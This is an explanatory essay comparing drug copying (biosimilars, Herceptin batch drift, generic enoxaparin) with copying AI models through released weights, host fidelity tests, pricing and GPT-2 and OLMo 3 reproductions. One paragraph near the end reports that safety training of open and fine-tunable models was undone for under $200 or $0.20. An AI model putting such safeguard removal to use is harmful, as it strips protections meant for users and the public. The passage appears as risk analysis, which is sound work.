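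By 2017 American and European regulators had approved more than 260 protein drugs made in engineered cells, and the published literature contained only three cases in which a drug's effects in patients seemed to have changed over time. One was Eprex. Another was the cancer antibody cetuximab. Patients who received the US-made version had 22% more of the drug in their blood than patients who received the European version, made by another company in a different factory, but a later trial found no difference in benefit or side effects. The third was the multiple sclerosis drug Rebif. Doctors reported a few more cases of a rare clotting disorder after its formulation changed, but worldwide reports have since shown no clear link.

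Three is probably an undercount. Doctors noticed a few extra cases of pure red cell aplasia because the condition is so unusual, but they might never notice that a drug had become 5% less effective against a common cancer. Even so, serious changes must be rare among so many products.

The 2003 article answered this by arguing that a maker changing its own process has records of every step, reference standards, and samples from intermediate stages, and usually changes only one thing. A copier has none of these and changes everything at once. Carson (2008), in *Biosimilars, Biogenerics, or Follow-On Biologics to Licensed Materials*, took nearly the opposite view, writing that each move to a larger scale or another factory is itself an attempt to make a biosimilar. Most such attempts had produced products that were the same for all practical purposes, but some had revealed troubling differences.

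Both are partly right. A maker's records save time and money by making it easier to find and fix what went wrong. But the final comparison uses the finished drug, which a copier can buy. Copying an antibody therefore takes years of laboratory work, but it can succeed.

### Batches that drifted

Companies that copy biologics have measured the originals and found that they change. Schiestl, Stangler and colleagues bought batches of Aranesp (a longer-acting relative of Eprex), the arthritis drug Enbrel, and rituximab that were on the market between 2007 and 2010. Their results, published in 2011, showed that all three drugs had changed noticeably while their labels stayed the same, according to GaBI Online's *Acceptable changes in quality for glycosylated biologicals*.

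The changes were abrupt. On rituximab, the share of one sugar structure that lacks fucose tripled from 0.4% to 1.2%, and the drug's cell-killing activity varied between batches. On Enbrel, the share of another structure fell from 50% to 30%. Zhu and colleagues think manufacturing changes were the likely cause. Regulators had presumably accepted those changes as harmless, but patients and doctors had no way of knowing that the drugs were now slightly different.

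Schiestl and colleagues' findings weaken the literal reading of "the process is the product." If Enbrel with 50% of a given sugar structure and Enbrel with 30% are the same medicine, then a copy with a level between the two shouldn't count as a different medicine just because another company made it.

The drift in Herceptin is harder to interpret, since it may have affected patients. Researchers developing a trastuzumab biosimilar tested up to 103 batches bought in Europe and the United States. *Drifts in ADCC-related quality attributes of Herceptin®* (2017) reports very consistent results for batches with expiry dates up to July 2018. In batches expiring from August 2018, the proportion of sugars without fucose fell below its earlier range, and the antibody's ability to recruit immune cells to kill cancer cells fell with it. In American batches expiring from June 2019, mannose-rich sugars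 increased and the killing activity rose again. The antibody bound to HER2 with the same strength throughout.

According to The Center for Biosimilars, 13 of the 25 Herceptin batches used in the clinical trial of the biosimilar, SB3, had drifted. In a follow-up of some of the patients, Pivot (2019) reported that after three years 91.9% of those who had received SB3 were alive without a recurrence or similar event, compared with 85.2% of those who had received Herceptin. The hazard ratio was 0.47, meaning events occurred about half as often with the copy. An unplanned analysis suggested that the weaker batches contributed to the gap.

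That would be a remarkable result, since the drug that fell short was the original, but it rested on 17 events in one group and 31 in the other. After five years, with 171 more patients in the follow-up, the figures were 79.8% for SB3 and 75.0% for Herceptin. The Center for Biosimilars reports a hazard ratio of 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.20, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, published in 2026, still treats the effect on patients as unsettled.

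According to the same article, routine monitoring of Herceptin did not reveal the drift. Companies developing biosimilars found it while working out their target ranges. The drift also made their work harder, because including the weaker batches would have widened the target range. The SB3 team excluded those batches to keep the range tight. Later batches of Herceptin returned to earlier levels.

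Drift hasn't disappeared since. *Drifts in N-Linked Glycosylation Result in ADCC Potency Variation of Perjeta®* reports that Chinese researchers found three distinct groups of batches of Perjeta, another breast cancer antibody, between August 2020 and October 2021. But other antibodies have been steady. Humira's manufacturing site and scale changed many times without any change in quality, according to *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*. Zhu and colleagues at the FDA measured 14 batches of trastuzumab and 12 of adalimumab bought between 2018 and 2022. The most common sugar structure ranged from 34% to 39% in trastuzumab and from 65% to 67% in adalimumab, and slow trends in other major structures amounted to about one percentage point. They suggest that a range of under 4% is a realistic benchmark for judging process changes and biosimilars. Without the manufacturing records,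 they could not say what had caused these small changes.

### Enoxaparin, a mixture that passed as a generic

Enoxaparin, the active ingredient of Lovenox, is harder to describe than most proteins. To make it, manufacturers extract heparin, a natural blood thinner, from the lining of pig intestines. Heparin consists of long sugar chains that differ in length and in the pattern of chemical groups along them. Manufacturers then break the chains into pieces about a third as long. The result is a mixture of a great many different molecules, and nobody has identified all of them.

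Aventis argued in its petition that a copier would have to isolate and sequence every chain to characterize the drug fully, which it said was impossible. On 23 July 2010 the FDA rejected the petition's main demands and approved a generic from Sandoz (FDA, 2010). The agency agreed that enoxaparin had not been "fully characterized" but found it "adequately characterized" for a generic. It granted one narrower request, that between 15% and 25% of the chains in any copy should end in a particular ring structure.

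The FDA said that a copier could show sameness by meeting five criteria together:

1. **Physical and chemical properties.** The copier compares the range of chain lengths and the overall chemical make-up. A conventional method sorts chains by size only roughly, so the FDA also wanted a more precise map of the lengths.

2. **Source and method of breaking the chains.** The heparin has to come from pig intestines, and the copier has to cut it with the same type of chemical reaction. Temperature, acidity and timing can differ.

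3. **Building blocks, fragments and sequences.** Enzymes cut the chains into their smallest units, which chemists identify and count. A partial digestion gives larger fragments that work like a fingerprint. The copier also reads the exact sequence of some of the chains.

4. **Laboratory activity.** The copy has to block clotting to the same extent in standard tests.

5. **Effect in people.** The copy has to have the same effect on clotting when people receive it.

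The criteria overlap on purpose, so that one can catch what another misses. As with a biosimilar, the copier compares its product with many batches of the original and allows for their variation. The FDA also expected applicants to check that the copy was no more likely than the original to provoke an immune reaction.

The method of cutting determines which pieces come out. The FDA gives the example of a chain with the units ABCDEDA. A reaction that tends to cut next to C leaves AB and CDEDA, while one that tends to cut next to D leaves ABC, DE and DA. Tinzaparin also comes from pig heparin, but it counts as a different drug because its maker cuts the heparin with an enzyme, which produces different pieces. If a copier starts with the same heparin and uses the same reaction, chemists can infer that most of the sequences will match, even if they haven't read every one.

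The rest of the evidence had to show that the conditions were right too. One applicant had made trial batches from the same source with the same reaction but under different conditions. They met important parts of the official standard then under discussion, including chain lengths and clotting activity, but the count of building blocks showed that they differed from Lovenox. This is good evidence that the third criterion can detect a poor copy that would pass simpler tests.

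The proof took a long time. The first applications for generic enoxaparin had reached the FDA by the end of 2003. A federal court ruled in 2007 that Aventis could not enforce its patents because it had withheld information from the patent office, and an appeals court agreed in May 2008. The first challenger's 180 days of exclusivity started that October and expired in March 2009, before the FDA had approved any challenger's product. After 2008, then, generic Lovenox was delayed mostly by the need for evidence and for the FDA's decision on it, unlike Humira's biosimilars.

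The United States classifies copies of enoxaparin, a mixture derived from pigs, as generics. European regulators regard the drug as a biological medicine and treat copies as biosimilars, according to *The United States Food and Drugs Administration Approves a Generic Enoxaparin*.

### Where the dividing line runs

In both cases, whether a new version counted as the same drug depended on how fully laboratories could characterize the product and how confident regulators were that the tests would reveal anything that mattered to patients. A living source evidently doesn't decide the question, because generic enoxaparin passed even though the drug comes from pigs. Genzyme's enzyme at first did not pass, even though the company made it by its own process.

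Knowledge of the process can make up for some missing measurements. The FDA's second criterion for enoxaparin concerns the manufacturing process, and copiers could meet it because Lovenox's label names the pig source and the type of reaction. Nobody outside AbbVie had comparable information about Humira's cells, so its copiers had to rely almost entirely on tests of the finished antibody and studies in people.

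As instruments improve, laboratory tests can show more about whether two drugs are the same. In 2010 the FDA wrote that direct sequencing of enoxaparin's chains had become possible only recently, and that better methods might lead to other ways of showing sameness. Protein analysis has improved too. In the 1990s mass spectrometers gave only a blurred picture of pegfilgrastim, a protein with a long synthetic chain attached. Newer ones can resolve the individual links of the chain, and can detect proteins left over from the cells that make a drug at one part per million. Pink Sheet's *FDA Approves Momenta/Sandoz' Lovenox Generic Without Need For Clinical Studies* (2010) suggested that the five criteria could guide the evidence needed for biosimilars. The FDA's more recent plan to drop most efficacy trials for biosimilars relies on the same kind of laboratory comparison.

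Even with better instruments, laboratories can miss an impurity that nobody has thought to look for, as with valsartan. In 2008 doctors reported severe allergic-type reactions to heparin. The cause was a synthetic contaminant, over-sulfated chondroitin sulfate, that had got into the active ingredient. Nuclear magnetic resonance could detect it, and laboratories had owned the machines for decades, but the official US standard for heparin did not require the test until after the reactions.

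A company trying to match a closed AI model has much the same problem. Even two training runs from one recipe produce different weights, so the company can only compare answers, and it may miss differences that its questions don't reveal.

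## Kimi K2 and the copying of released weights

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its language model Kimi K2 in July 2025. It has also published the weights of later models, including K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anyone who downloads one of these files has the model itself, not just its answers, so Kimi is about as favourable a case for fast copying as AI has, much as atorvastatin was in medicine. Copying the file is easy, and differences between copies arise when people run it.

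### Copying the file

K2 has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. A line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer that in about 67 minutes. Moonshot first released K2 at 8 bits per parameter, so the original download would have taken a little over two hours. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the programmer Willison (2026) gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. That download would take about three and a half hours on the same line.

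The copier can then verify that the copy is exact by comparing its checksum with the publisher's. A checksum is a short string of digits that a hash function calculates from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different checksum. The widely used SHA-256 function has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible results, so a damaged file has practically no chance of matching by accident.

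A copy of Kimi K2's released weights is identical to the original. No generic drug matches its original so exactly, since regulators require only bioequivalence. A generic also takes years to develop, while K2 can be downloaded in an afternoon.

There was also no legal wait, because Moonshot released K2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and added one condition. According to Willison, a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

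### Running the copy

To run a model, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory close to its processors, and K2 is too large for any single chip. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites Moonshot's deployment guide, in which the smallest setup for the 8-bit weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens has 16 Nvidia H200 or H20 chips.

K2's design reduces computation but not memory use. The model uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, but the chips have to hold all of them because the selection changes with each token. Vultr, a cloud company, ran the later K2.5 on a server with eight AMD chips and 2 terabytes of chip memory. The server produced at most 7,327 tokens a second and reached its limit at about 750 simultaneous requests, or roughly ten tokens a second per request.

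Such chips typically sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so a machine that can run K2 costs hundreds of thousands. Most individuals can't afford that, but it is less than it costs to develop a generic tablet. A company can also rent the machine by the hour, or pay a host, a business that runs published models on its own machines and charges by the token.

Who can run a copy therefore depends on who can get chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the right kind of chip. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters that researchers have counted, and China has about 15%. An organization in another country can download K3, but it will probably have to run the model on a foreign company's machines or choose a smaller, weaker one. According to Mozilla's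 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below the top score on a composite of benchmarks, and the best that runs on a single server scores ten points below it.

### The same weights on different hosts

Soon after K2 came out, users noticed that it worked better on some hosts than on others. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the test the company released in response, which anyone can run against a host.

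The test focuses on tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to another program, for example to search the web or run code. Other software can act on a tool call only if its format is exactly right. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tester sends the host a fixed set of 4,000 requests, each containing a conversation and a list of available tools, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. The F1 score measures whether the host's copy calls a tool in the same cases as the original. It combines the share of the host's calls that the original also made with the share of the original's calls that the host also made. Schema accuracy is the proportion of calls in the correct format.

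An engineer's attempt to pass this test shows how much can go wrong with perfect weights. vLLM is a free program that many hosts use to run models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts how the engineer downloaded a September 2025 version of K2, ran it on vLLM with the standard settings, and got 218 valid tool calls. Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 from the same requests. The engineer traced the shortfall to three faults in the software around the weights:

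- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model its turn has begun. The program dropped, as a security precaution, any setting that the model's files did not explicitly declare, and this was one of them. The model then simply carried on with the user's text.
- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM turned it into a list, and the code for that list ended up in the text that the model read.
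- The model sometimes labelled its calls in the wrong format, because it imitated labels that another system had left earlier in the conversation, and vLLM then threw the calls away. Moonshot's own service rewrites such labels before the model sees them.

Moonshot's engineers updated the small configuration files that come with the weights, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, with an F1 score of 84%. But 318 calls still failed, many because the model called tools it had not been given. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM did not have.

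Nobody changed the weights. The fault resembles the one in Budeprion XL, where the bupropion itself was fine. Moonshot published the weights but not everything else that made its own service work, just as a drug's label leaves out part of the tablet's formula. The main difference is that Moonshot helped fix the copy, which brand companies have little reason to do for a generic.

Moonshot has since widened the test. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which it published with K2.6, attributes many complaints about poor scores to wrong settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The company then found widespread differences between hosts that these settings could not explain. The new version first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then tests image input, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers, which reveal errors that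 short benchmarks miss. The full test took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can test their systems before customers use them.

Moonshot sells access to its models, so it gains when rival hosts look unreliable. In medicine, the company copying a drug runs the tests and a regulator checks them. For Kimi K2, Moonshot designed the test and supplied the reference answers, and nobody can stop a host that does badly from selling access.

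### Checking a host from outside

A customer using a model on someone else's server sees only its answers and cannot run a checksum on the weights file. The host may have quantized the model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. This saves memory and money but can make the answers worse. The host may also have trained the model further or replaced it with a cheaper one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether a host's answers match those of the published weights. The tester gives the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, and collects several answers from each. The test then calculates how often, on average, two answers have the same character in the same position, for pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the host, and pairs with one answer from each. Adding the first two averages and subtracting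 twice the third gives a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers.

Suppose that answers from the trusted copy agree with one another at 12% of positions, and so do answers from the host. If the trusted copy's answers also agree with the host's at 12% of positions, the distance is 0.12 + 0.12 − (2 × 0.12) = 0. If they agree at only 10%, the distance is 0.04. Gao and colleagues simulated how large the distance gets by chance when both sets of answers come from the trusted copy, and they flagged a host only when its distance was larger than chance would likely produce.

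They first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, by quantizing them or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test caught the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 services from nine companies, each selling one of four Llama models from Meta. They counted a service as faithful if it matched the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven matched neither: all four of Perplexity's services, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of one model was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

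Some of the 20 services that passed may not have been serving the original model. Under Gao and colleagues' test, a host is presumed to be serving the right model unless there is strong evidence against it, so an altered model is more likely to pass when the sample is small. A small sample has the opposite effect in a bioequivalence study, where the copier must show that its drug is equivalent.

Those results are more than two years old, and the hosts have had time to improve, but later audits still find differences. *DiFR* (2025) includes a small study of Llama 3.1 8B hosts. Their scores varied substantially, with Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra furthest from the 16-bit reference. DeepInfra had passed every test in 2024. Some of the gaps may have been harmless, because a host that formats conversations slightly differently will also get a different score.

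In the newest audit, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested DeepSeek's own service and six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model. They sent each one 12 fixed prompts many times, asked for a single-token reply, and compared the frequency of each reply with the probabilities that DeepSeek's service reports. The score is about zero when the two agree. DeepSeek's own service scored −0.0007, while the six hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, far more than chance could explain. Tencent sells cloud services, so it competes with several of these hosts. The test cannot show whether a host had quantized the model, was running an older version, or had set up its software differently.

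Even these differences may not matter for most uses. Wu and colleagues found little connection between a host's score and its accuracy on hard science questions. Long tasks may suffer more, because a model that works through hundreds of steps has more chances to go wrong. DigitalOcean's answers were the most erratic of any host's in a separate test of long replies. On that host, the model completed 82.6% of command-line tasks in the quarter that needed the least output and 13.6% in the quarter that needed the most. This is weak evidence that the choice of host matters more on long tasks, because longer tasks are harder on any host and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison service did not grow steadily with length.

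The FDA decided how large a difference is too large for generics, but no regulator has done so for hosts. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests hosts continuously, proposes counting a host as faithful if its fidelity score is at least 99.5 out of 100 and as "quantized or modified" if it falls below 95. The score measures how closely the host's answers match the original's, so a host that scores below 95 could still do a customer's job well.

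### Prices

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese service that directs customers' requests to different hosts. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1.

In the FDA's analysis of generics, the price fell by more than 95% once six or more producers were competing. There was no such drop among the 29 hosts, most of which charged close to the developer's own price for popular models. They differed much more in speed, reliability and how long a text they accepted. Some hosts were slow to respond to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while others were slow on nearly 5%. When a request failed, some sent back an empty reply marked as a success.

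The developers' own prices were already low, and a host has to pay for chips and electricity for every answer, whereas a pill maker can press one more tablet for very little. Competition can push the price down to the host's cost but not below it for long. Still, Li and colleagues calculate that sending 1.5 million requests for the small model Qwen3-32B to well-chosen hosts cost 4,577 yuan, against 7,355 at the official price, a saving of 37.8%. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which sells this kind of service.

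However, Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that open-weight models cost about 84% less per token than closed ones on OpenRouter, an American platform that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Nagle and Yue credit competition among hosts, but the model developers' own low prices probably explain at least as much, since the hosts that Li and colleagues studied followed those prices closely.

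The developers don't always keep their prices low. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, the first such increase for an open model. Customers who object can switch to another host of the same weights, which they can't do when the owner of a closed model raises its price.

### How much use open-weight models win

In 2025 the low prices attracted relatively few customers. Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and more than 95% of the revenue, although they cost six times as much on average. Customers often paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching all those customers would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter that year, and about $24.8 billion across the whole market. The market-wide figure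 is much less certain because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Nagle also holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

They don't conclude that the customers were irrational. Changing models takes work, and some buyers trust a familiar brand more or are wary of foreign models. Benchmarks don't measure everything customers care about. Humira also kept its market after cheaper copies arrived, but rebates were part of the reason, and they have no obvious equivalent on OpenRouter.

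Open-weight models' share of use grew quickly in 2026. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports an OpenRouter snapshot in which they had 69.1% of tokens, compared with the 20% that Nagle and Yue found. Mozilla counts eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August, seven of them from China. That month a DeepSeek model became the first open model to receive the most requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. An article quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) put the share of Chinese models, most of which are open, at more than 60%.

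Open models still have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. In 2025 they had a fifth of the tokens at a sixth of the price, which would have given them about 4% of spending. That fits Nagle and Yue's revenue figure. If the price gap had stayed the same, 69% of the tokens would bring in about 27% of spending. The true share could be higher, because the best open models are no longer so cheap. Mozilla puts the price of the leading open model at 60% of the leading closed model's.

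Better models seem to explain the shift more than lower prices do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025, but that K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models popular. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10% lower was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. That figure comes from comparing different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, so it doesn't show how use would change if a seller cut the price of one model.

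OpenRouter's data probably overstate the shift, because its customers are developers who can change models by editing a line of code, and the data exclude subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. But open models are also popular elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues note that the host Fireworks alone reports handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

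Businesses find open models harder to put to work than closed ones. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached finished products less often, by 12 percentage points. Of the roughly 1,400 people asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security and legal compliance, and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% named the quality of the models. Closed services usually come with security certificates and privacy guarantees that a company would otherwise have to arrange itself. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but these results don't especially favor open models.

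A customer can move between hosts that run the same weights almost as easily as a pharmacist can substitute one generic for another. Moving from a closed model to K3 is more like changing a patient's prescription to a different drug for the same condition, and customers test K3 first. On OpenRouter, this second kind of switch took over a year to get going, much longer than generic atorvastatin needed to take half of Lipitor's prescriptions. It has already gone much further than the copies of Humira had by mid-2024, and its uptake looks more like that of the copies of Avastin and Herceptin.

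### A generic, or a gift of the master cell bank

Comparing released weights to a generic drug works well for the file itself but less well for what people can do with it. A biologic's cell line may be a better comparison. If AbbVie gave vials from Humira's master cell bank to anyone who asked, each recipient could grow its own adalimumab without spending years engineering cells, but would still need tanks, growth medium and skilled staff. The results would probably differ from one factory to the next, as Genzyme's enzyme did when the company moved the same cells to larger tanks. Hosts that run identical weights on different software are in much the same position.

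The recipients could also change the cells, for instance by inserting a gene for an enzyme that alters the sugars on the antibody, and grow an improved version. A maker of atorvastatin cannot do anything similar, because an altered molecule is a new drug with no evidence that it is safe or effective. People routinely alter weights by training a published model further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning). They also quantize models, merge several into one, and publish the results for others to alter again. By 2025 Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, had more than two million models, according to Gomes. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that many of these descend from a fairly small number of original releases.

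Some of the changes remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Closed models are vulnerable too. Gomes cites a study in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI can detect such a customer and close the account. Fine-tuning a model as large as K3 takes far more computing and skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

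A company can't take back cells or model weights once it has shared them. AbbVie could ask for its vials of cells, but by then the recipients would have frozen thousands more. A drug's published structure can't be withdrawn either, but regulators can still have bad copies recalled, as they did with the contaminated valsartan. A developer that hosts its own model has similar powers, such as monitoring use, cutting off abusers, updating the safeguards and shutting the model down, but Toh and Jain point out that it loses these over every downloaded copy. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous flaw in K3, it could publish a corrected version, but only people who installed it would be protected. Toh and Jain conclude that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable models, while Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter limits before release because they can do so little afterwards.

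The comparison with cells is imperfect because cells mutate as they divide, while a weight file stays the same however many times people copy it. A generic drug better illustrates how quickly and cheaply a released model can spread, but a cell bank is more useful for understanding what happens next, including changes the original developer would never have made.

It also shows more clearly what the recipients don't learn. Vials of cells would not show them how AbbVie had screened its cell lines or why it had chosen this one. Moonshot has shared more than that. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run large models. But according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot described how it had collected the training data without releasing the data, so outsiders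 can't repeat the training run. A rival that wants a model like K3 can avoid the most expensive part of the work by starting from K3's weights and training them further. To train such a model from the beginning, it has to gather its own data and pay for its own run.

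## GPT-2 and OLMo 3, training runs whose recipe is public

GPT-2 and OLMo 3 give a better idea of what it takes to repeat a training run when the recipe is available, as K3's is not. Many people have used public code and data to reproduce GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab in Seattle, released OLMo 3 in late 2025 with nearly everything that went into making it.

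### Reproducing GPT-2

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights and described its design but did not release the training text. People who reproduce the model use other web text, so they only approximate OpenAI's recipe. The largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. The usual estimate of its training cost is $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, takes these numbers from a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page, so the true cost may have been different.

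Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has reproduced GPT-2 several times with code that anyone can run. In May 2024, a run of the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, took 90 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost $20, according to Willison (2024). In later runs he aimed to reproduce the largest version, each time using one server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips.

| Run | Hours | Cost | Test of a match |
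|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 168 | $43,000 | |
| Karpathy's llm.c, July 2024 | 24 | $672 | HellaSwag |
| Karpathy's nanochat, October 2025 | 12 | about $290 | CORE |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | CORE |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | CORE |

HellaSwag is a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Matching GPT-2 on it is weak evidence of a match overall, and Karpathy noted at the time that the evaluations were not comprehensive, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). The nanochat project uses CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks on which 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and a new model must score higher to count as a match. The January model scored 0.2585 and the March model 0.2571. These margins are small and, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify,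 the score can be noisy, so luck may have helped.

This rule is looser than bioequivalence, under which a copy fails if it delivers too much or too little of the drug. It also doesn't require the same design. Karpathy's model has a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), a different way of tracking word order, and extra components that GPT-2 lacks. It is a new model that does about as well as GPT-2 on a chosen set of tests.

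A reproduction can match the original model on one test but not on others. For *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025), the blogger suzyahyah trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's data. The result matched the original on HellaSwag, but not on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, or on predicting text from Wikipedia.

The hobbyist Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, had a similar problem with models trained on 3.2 billion tokens. OpenAI's small GPT-2 still did better after fine-tuning to follow instructions. Before doubling the amount of training, Thomas wrote down a 90% chance that the new models would also do worse. One likely reason is that OpenAI's model was trained on far more tokens, possibly around 100 billion counting repeats.

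### Where the savings came from

The cost of training the largest GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) tries to break down the first part of that fall, from about $50,000 in 2019 (a higher estimate than Karpathy's) to $672 in 2024.

Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware. A TPU v3 could do 420 trillion operations a second and cost $8 an hour, while an H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion and cost $3.44. Another factor of 3 comes from the data and how Karpathy used it. OpenAI trained on only about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, and probably went through it ten times or more. Karpathy trained on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, using each one once. Dividing $50,000 by 10 and then by 3 gives about $1,670. The remaining factor of 2 to 2.5,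 which brings the cost down to $672, would be due to software that keeps the chips busier.

The hardware factor is probably too high. Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion applies when the chip can skip zeros in the calculation, which ordinary training doesn't do. Without skipping zeros, the H100's peak is half as high, so hardware accounts for a factor of about 5.5 and software for 4 or more. Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, because OpenAI never reported how many times GPT-2 went through its data, and estimates range from 12 to 100.

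The savings since 2024 are easier to explain because the chips stayed the same. The server's rental price fell only from $28 to $24 an hour, while the training time fell from 24 hours to about three. Better methods and data therefore account for nearly all of the ninefold saving between July 2024 and January 2026, although the two runs aimed at different tests. In March 2026, according to the project's own page, *nanochat*, a change of data alone, to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

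Better training methods alone can also greatly reduce training time, as a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows. Contestants train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text, using the same data and the same eight H100s. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR's researcher classified each record with the help of an AI system and found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and new ideas for 1.6.

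Somebody reproducing an old model therefore benefits mostly from what others have published since. The records leave out failed ideas, so they don't show how much work the contestants put in. Some of the tricks also fail on larger models, and drug makers have the same trouble when they move to larger tanks. Karpathy had to retune one setting after moving to a bigger model, and concluded that developers should test settings at the size they intend to train.

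### OLMo 3, with everything published

OLMo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute published the training code, the logs, the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training), the exact mix of text it trained on, and the larger pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which it drew that mix. Moonshot's release is like vials from a cell bank, while this one is more like the cell bank itself, with the batch records and frozen samples from every step.

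*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The first 47 days produced a base model, which continues text but hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant. The base model trained first on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, which took most of that time, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material, such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents.

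The institute spent the last nine days training the model to reason step by step and follow instructions. Researchers don't yet have a good theory for choosing the settings at this stage, so the institute ran several versions and kept the best. Because the cluster was unstable, it also lost at least a day of a five-day reinforcement learning run, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. After the first release, the institute continued that run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make an improved version called OLMo 3.1 Think, which added about $226,000 at the same price.

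Somebody with the same cluster and budget could repeat all of this, and might do it faster. At the training speed Ettinger and colleagues report, the main stage would have taken about 780,000 chip-hours without interruptions. It took about 977,000, so crashes and other engineering trouble seem to have added about a quarter. A single server with eight H100s would need nearly 14 years to run 977,000 chip-hours.

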